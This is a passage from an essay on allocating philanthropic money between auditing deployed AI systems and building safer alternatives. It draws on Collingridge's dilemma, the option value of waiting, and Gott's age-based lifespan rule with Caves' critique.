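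A single attempt at a frontier model has most of those features. By Collingridge's standard, several small projects using different methods would be better than one large alternative. He accepted losing some economies of scale in return for flexibility. But a small AI project may never become good enough to compete, in which case it hasn't kept an option open.

He also warned that competition can narrow people's choices, because companies that all try to improve the same technology stop looking for others. That gives donors a good reason to fund methods that leading labs neglect, since the labs will pay for improvements to language models anyway.

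Critics think the dilemma divides a technology's life too neatly into early and late. Genus and Stirling describe work on the middle period, when people can still shape a technology as they learn about it. This objection applies quite well to AI products, because companies release new versions every few months and can correct some faults each time. The dilemma applies better to the choice of method and to uses that become part of institutions, such as software that courts rely on.

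Collingridge also said little about who should decide. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted to include people who are usually left out of decisions about technology, but he didn't explain how to identify them or give them influence over companies and governments. A donor who funds an audit on behalf of job applicants has the same problem, because the applicants have no say in what the donor funds.

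### Paying to wait

If a choice is hard to reverse, a donor may do better to wait for more information. Economists compare the ability to wait with owning an option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck are known for applying this idea to investment.

Suppose an alternative would cost a donor $10 million to build. It would prevent $30 million worth of harm if the incumbent technology is long-lived and none if it isn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Starting now has an expected benefit of $15 million, so the average net gain is $5 million. If the donor could wait a year and find out which case is true, the delay would reduce the benefit to $25 million, but the donor would build only if the incumbent is long-lived. The net gain would then be $15 million half the time and zero otherwise, or $7.5 million on average, so waiting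 is better by $2.5 million.

The donor should pay at most that $2.5 million for the chance to wait, for example by funding research into which faults persist from one version to the next. If waiting would cut the benefit below $20 million because users were settling on the incumbent, the donor should start now.

Watching a technology for a year seldom settles whether it will last. In the model with even odds between a λ of 1 and a λ of 0.1, a technology that survives for a year is 71 percent likely to be the long-lived kind. That is a useful improvement on 50 percent, but it leaves a 29 percent chance of building for a technology that is likely to disappear soon.

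The value of waiting to learn more is generally a reason to start with exposure, because an auditing group can stop after any audit and move its staff to another system. A builder can keep some of the same flexibility by working in stages, as LawZero could by testing a small Predictor first. The argument against waiting is strongest when lock-in is close, because a donor who waits for certainty may find that nobody wants to switch to the safer alternative by then.

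### Guessing remaining life from age

Donors who have no other evidence of how long a technology will last could start with its age, using a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993. If someone sees a thing at a random moment in its existence, there is a 50 percent chance that it is in the first half of its life, and so will last at least as long again. There is also a 95 percent chance that the moment falls in the middle 95 percent of its life, in which case its remaining life will be between one thirty-ninth of its present age and 39 times that age (Gott 2007, *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*).

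ChatGPT is four years old. Under Gott's rule, it has an even chance of lasting at least another four years and a 95 percent chance of lasting between about five weeks and 156 years. The second range is so wide that almost any plan would fit it.

Gott has tested the rule on several groups. Of the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway on the day he published it, 40 had closed by 2007, all within the predicted limits. The 95 percent range was right for 295 of the 313 world leaders in power when he published it and wrong for 17, with one case undecided.

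The main objection to Gott's rule comes from the physicist Carlton Caves, who argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that the rule is true of a group of things chosen without regard to their age but tells people very little about one whose age they know. About half the spectators at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives, but people know roughly how long humans live, so they wouldn't give a 60-year-old spectator an even chance of reaching 120. Caves concludes that the rule is suitable only when nobody can identify a time scale like the human lifespan.

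To make the point, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching twice its present age. For each of the six dogs older than ten, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott refused. By June 2008 all six were dead, and Caves would have won $6,000.

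Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that the rule should work for all 24 dogs as a group. Caves thinks Gott conceded the point with this reply, since Gott had applied the rule to many individual things whose ages he knew.

The exchange matters to donors because they have to decide about particular technologies. For a model version, they can look up the retirement date or the lifespans of earlier versions, and both are better guides than age. Gott agrees that extra information helps. Based only on how long President Clinton had been in office by May 1993, Gott's method predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more days. Using the records of earlier presidents and constitutional rules, Gott narrowed the range to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton left after 2,795.

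For a method such as the language model, donors have no comparable list of earlier cases, so Gott's rule is a more defensible starting point. It implies that a technology's yearly rate of replacement is one divided by its age, so the rate falls as the technology gets older. For something four years old, the chance of lasting *t* more years is 4/(4 + *t*). With the earlier figures and a ten-year limit, exposure is worth 0.45 and building 0.75. Without a limit, both values are infinite, because the chances shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. No donor should take that literally, and it is one more reason to choose a limit in advance.

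Gott also says that wedding guests shouldn't use the rule to predict how long the marriage will last, because they have come to see it begin and so aren't observing it at a random moment. People often ask how long an AI technology will survive because it has just launched or because share prices have just crashed, and neither is a random moment.

### What would move the split

The table starts from the case where λ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1, in which building was ahead. It shows how far each assumption can change, with the others held fixed, before exposure overtakes building.

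| Assumption | Starting value | Building stays ahead if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm that building removes | 30% | Above 14% |
| Share of harm that exposure removes | 10% | Below 21% |
| Time before building works | 3.5 years | Below 10.9 years |
| Chance that the technology is long-lived | 50% | Above 4% |
| Period in which benefits count | No limit | Longer than 5.9 years |

In this example, building can do more good than exposure even if the alternative arrives very late, but not if it is ineffective. If an alternative reduces harm only by displacing existing systems and attracts 1 percent of users, exposure would do more good however long the technology lasted. A builder who expects few users therefore has to show that larger companies will copy the work. Evidence that they do would be a stronger reason to move money towards building than a good argument that language models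 will last.

The delay before a safer alternative works matters much more with a time limit. If only the next ten years count, the alternative has to start working within about 5.4 years. A prototype that shortened the expected delay from seven years to four would then change the decision, but it wouldn't change the decision of a donor with no time limit.

The evidence that would favour exposure is mostly about how companies respond to it. If re-audits showed that companies usually fix published faults and that the fixes carry over to later versions, exposure could remove well over 10 percent of the harm. If companies stopped responding, it could remove almost none, and even an alternative that is unlikely to succeed might be a better use of the money.

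These thresholds all compare spending everything on exposure with spending everything on building. A mixture is usually better because of *diminishing returns*. Tarsney notes that money devoted to any one objective tends to achieve less as the total grows. For example, the first auditing group can test the most harmful systems, while the tenth has to look for something the others missed.

If four times the money achieves only twice as much, and the values are 1.06 for building and 0.51 for exposure, the best split is about 81 percent for building and 19 percent for exposure. This split achieves 11 percent more than spending everything on building. An equal split achieves only 6 percent less than the best one, so a donor who is unsure of the numbers loses little by dividing the money evenly.

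The 81 percent applies to everyone's combined spending, not to each donor's. If other funders already put 98 percent of the money into building, the next dollar would do more than three times as much good spent on exposure as on building, even though building should get the larger share overall.

The first dollars spent on a project sometimes achieve less than later ones. Half the money needed to train a useful model may produce nothing usable, while half an auditing budget still pays for some audits. A small donor who can't fund a complete alternative should therefore join with others, pay for a defined part of a larger project, or leave building to someone else.
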